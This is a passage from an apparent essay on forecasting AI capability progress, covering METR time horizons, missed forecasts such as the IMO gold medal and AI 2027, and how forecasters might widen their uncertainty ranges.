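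The arrival of reasoning models is the best evidence for the craft view in the aggregate data. Nobody could have predicted it from the earlier curve, and the simple random walk assumes that the drift never changes. But the new method made the curve steeper without causing a sudden jump, so a forecaster who updated regularly could have captured most of the change.

There is also a limit to the time horizons METR can measure, because it needs some tasks that a model can't do, and it was running out of them. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, which would take more than a year even if the time horizon grew tenfold a year. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real. METR responded in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present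 this update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

A doubling may also mean different things at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, the leading models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so the chart may exaggerate how much they improved in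 that period, but this can't explain the fast growth since then.

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. METR scored all its original tasks automatically, none involved other agents, and few penalised mistakes. He also criticises the small and unrepresentative group of people whose times set the scale. These objections are serious if the horizon is read as a measure of useful work, but weaker if it is used to track progress, provided that the tasks and timings stay the same.

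Companies also respond to the chart. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to outdo each other's time horizons, and enormous spending on data centres in the hope that the curve keeps rising. Such competition can help a trend continue, as it probably did for Moore's law, but it also means the trend could break for financial reasons unrelated to the state of research.

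### Forecasts that got the speed wrong

Forecasters can name the right development but get its timing wrong. They can also miss an important development because they hadn't thought to ask about it.

The best-known case of forecasters underestimating the speed of AI progress involves MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score a year ahead. Models at the time solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the actual result was about 50%. They also overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

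The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Together with the results on the MATH benchmark, this suggests that people have tended to underestimate AI progress in mathematics, although one surprise doesn't prove a low probability was wrong.

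Extending a trend doesn't protect forecasters from such errors. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used METR's trend to predict the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by March, and that her guess for December had risen to over 100.

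Cotra's original range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8 doublings, so a true horizon of 100 hours would be about 2.5 standard deviations above her median. That would be a large forecasting error, but the evidence for it is still weak because it relies on a very noisy estimate for one model and on a second guess. Cotra also doubts that the concept of a time horizon will keep its meaning, because a month-long software project is often a collection of shorter tasks. A model that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much longer projects by dividing them up.

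*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, missed in the opposite direction. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam, a much harsher critic, estimates that this task length is more than 100 times too long for real research work. Mowshowitz, by contrast, says the speed-up at Anthropic puts the world several months ahead of the scenario.

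Both could be right. The scenario predicted that research would speed up because agents worked alone for long periods. If Anthropic did double its pace mainly by having AI assist people, the scenario was roughly right about the acceleration but wrong about its cause.

### Two trends from the same agents

Naam bases his estimate mostly on what agents do inside AI companies. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend using the capability index (ECI), with the horizon doubling about every five points, gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the gap between the two sets of horizons has been growing.

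OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more optimistic account. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take a person four to eight hours.

We can compare the two accounts by fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's four numbers, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks. This rough calculation is our own, and it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those we fit it to.

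| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same agents improved quickly by one standard and slowly by the other. The curve flattened between March and October, which means agents got much better at long tasks but still often failed at short ones. Length may matter less than the type of work. OpenAI reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments.

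Seven months of data from one company is too little to show which trend will last. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would make progress look slower than it was. But the comparison shows that before choosing a trend to extend, a forecaster has to decide how reliable an AI system must be. A 50% success rate may be enough when a person can quickly check the result and try again, but it's of little use for work that nobody checks.

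### Forecasts that missed the kind of change

Failures to foresee a new kind of ability are harder to count than errors about speed, because forecasting tournaments hardly ever record them. Someone has to think of an ability before anyone can assign it a probability. The long list of errors about speed may therefore reflect the questions people asked more than how AI tends to surprise them.

*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone in 2013 could have extended the trend in speech recognition and made a fair guess at the scores for 2015, but that trend would not have helped them predict the rapid improvement in reading comprehension after 2016. By 2018 language models were beating people on one reading test but were still useless for most tasks, so even someone who had tracked the right benchmark would have overestimated what the models could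 do.

A more dramatic case may have occurred in November 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A claim this large needs careful checking by independent mathematicians. If the proof holds up, forecasters who tracked mathematics scores could have expected models to keep improving, but they could not have predicted from those scores that this problem would be solved or that it would happen in 2026.

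The craft view gives us more reason to expect forecasts to be wrong about which abilities AI will gain than about how fast it will progress. When nobody can explain what a method does, it is hard to predict what else it will do. A steady trend in an aggregate measure doesn't help much, because the measure can rise at a constant rate while the abilities behind it change completely.

### From aggregate scores down to methods

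The evidence suggests that forecasts can be ranked by difficulty. The ratings are judgements, and most rely on only a few years of data.

| What to forecast | How well it works | What usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training loss of a planned model | Well | The recipe or the data changes |
| An index of many benchmarks, a year or two ahead | Fairly well, as a wide range | A new method changes the slope |
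| Time horizon on checkable tasks | Direction well, exact level poorly | The test runs out of hard tasks |
| Reliability on real work | Poorly so far | There is little data, and tasks differ greatly |
| A particular ability | Poorly | It may not have an earlier trend |
| The date of a milestone | Poorly | Small errors in the rate become years |
| The method behind the next advance | Hardly at all | Nobody has found it yet |

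An index such as an average benchmark score is easier to forecast than the individual scores in it, except when one method improves many abilities at once, as reinforcement learning did for mathematics and programming.

Dates are hard to predict even when the milestone is a number on a chart. In the worked example, we expected nine doublings after three years. Under the same assumptions, the upper edge of the range reaches nine doublings after about 1.9 years and the lower edge after about 5.4. The milestone could be late by much more than it could be early, because a slow trend takes longer to cover the same distance and uncertainty keeps growing in the meantime. If the milestone is artificial general intelligence, people also disagree about what would count, which adds an error that no trend can reduce.

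Methods are the hardest to forecast because predicting one in detail comes close to inventing it. Forecasters can still identify areas where a new method is likely. In 2016, for example, it was reasonable to expect that someone would replace recurrent networks, but predicting that the replacement would rely on attention alone would have required making most of the discovery.

### What a forecaster should change

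If the craft view is right, a forecaster should mainly widen the range and keep the same midpoint. In the worked example, raising *s* from one to two doublings a year changes the forecast from nine doublings plus or minus 4.6 to nine plus or minus 9.2. The wider range includes both no progress at all and a 300,000-fold increase, so the unpredictability of research makes very fast progress more likely as well as very slow progress.

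Forecasters should also allow for changes in the slope, which the simple formula leaves out. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a trend continues at three doublings a year, a 10% chance that the rate halves and a 10% chance that it doubles. After three years this gives nine, 4.5 or 18 doublings, before any random shocks. The median is still nine, but either of the unlikely cases would lead to a very different world from the median case.

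Forecasters should also pay more attention to inputs, such as spending on experiments. If builders advance by trying many things, a fall in that spending would be a better warning of slower progress than arguments about whether the field is a science. Before treating judgement as a barrier to automation, forecasters should find out how much of builders' time it takes and whether cheap tests can replace some of it.

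Testing new models early and broadly is likely to be a better guide to their particular abilities than extrapolating from past trends. If a company tests only for the abilities it expects, its users will be the ones who discover the others.

People who act on a forecast should plan for the early edge of the range as well as the middle. For example, nine doublings might make necessary a safeguard that takes two years to build. In the worked example, the central date for nine doublings is three years away but the early edge is only 1.9 years away, so waiting until the central date is two years away may be too late.
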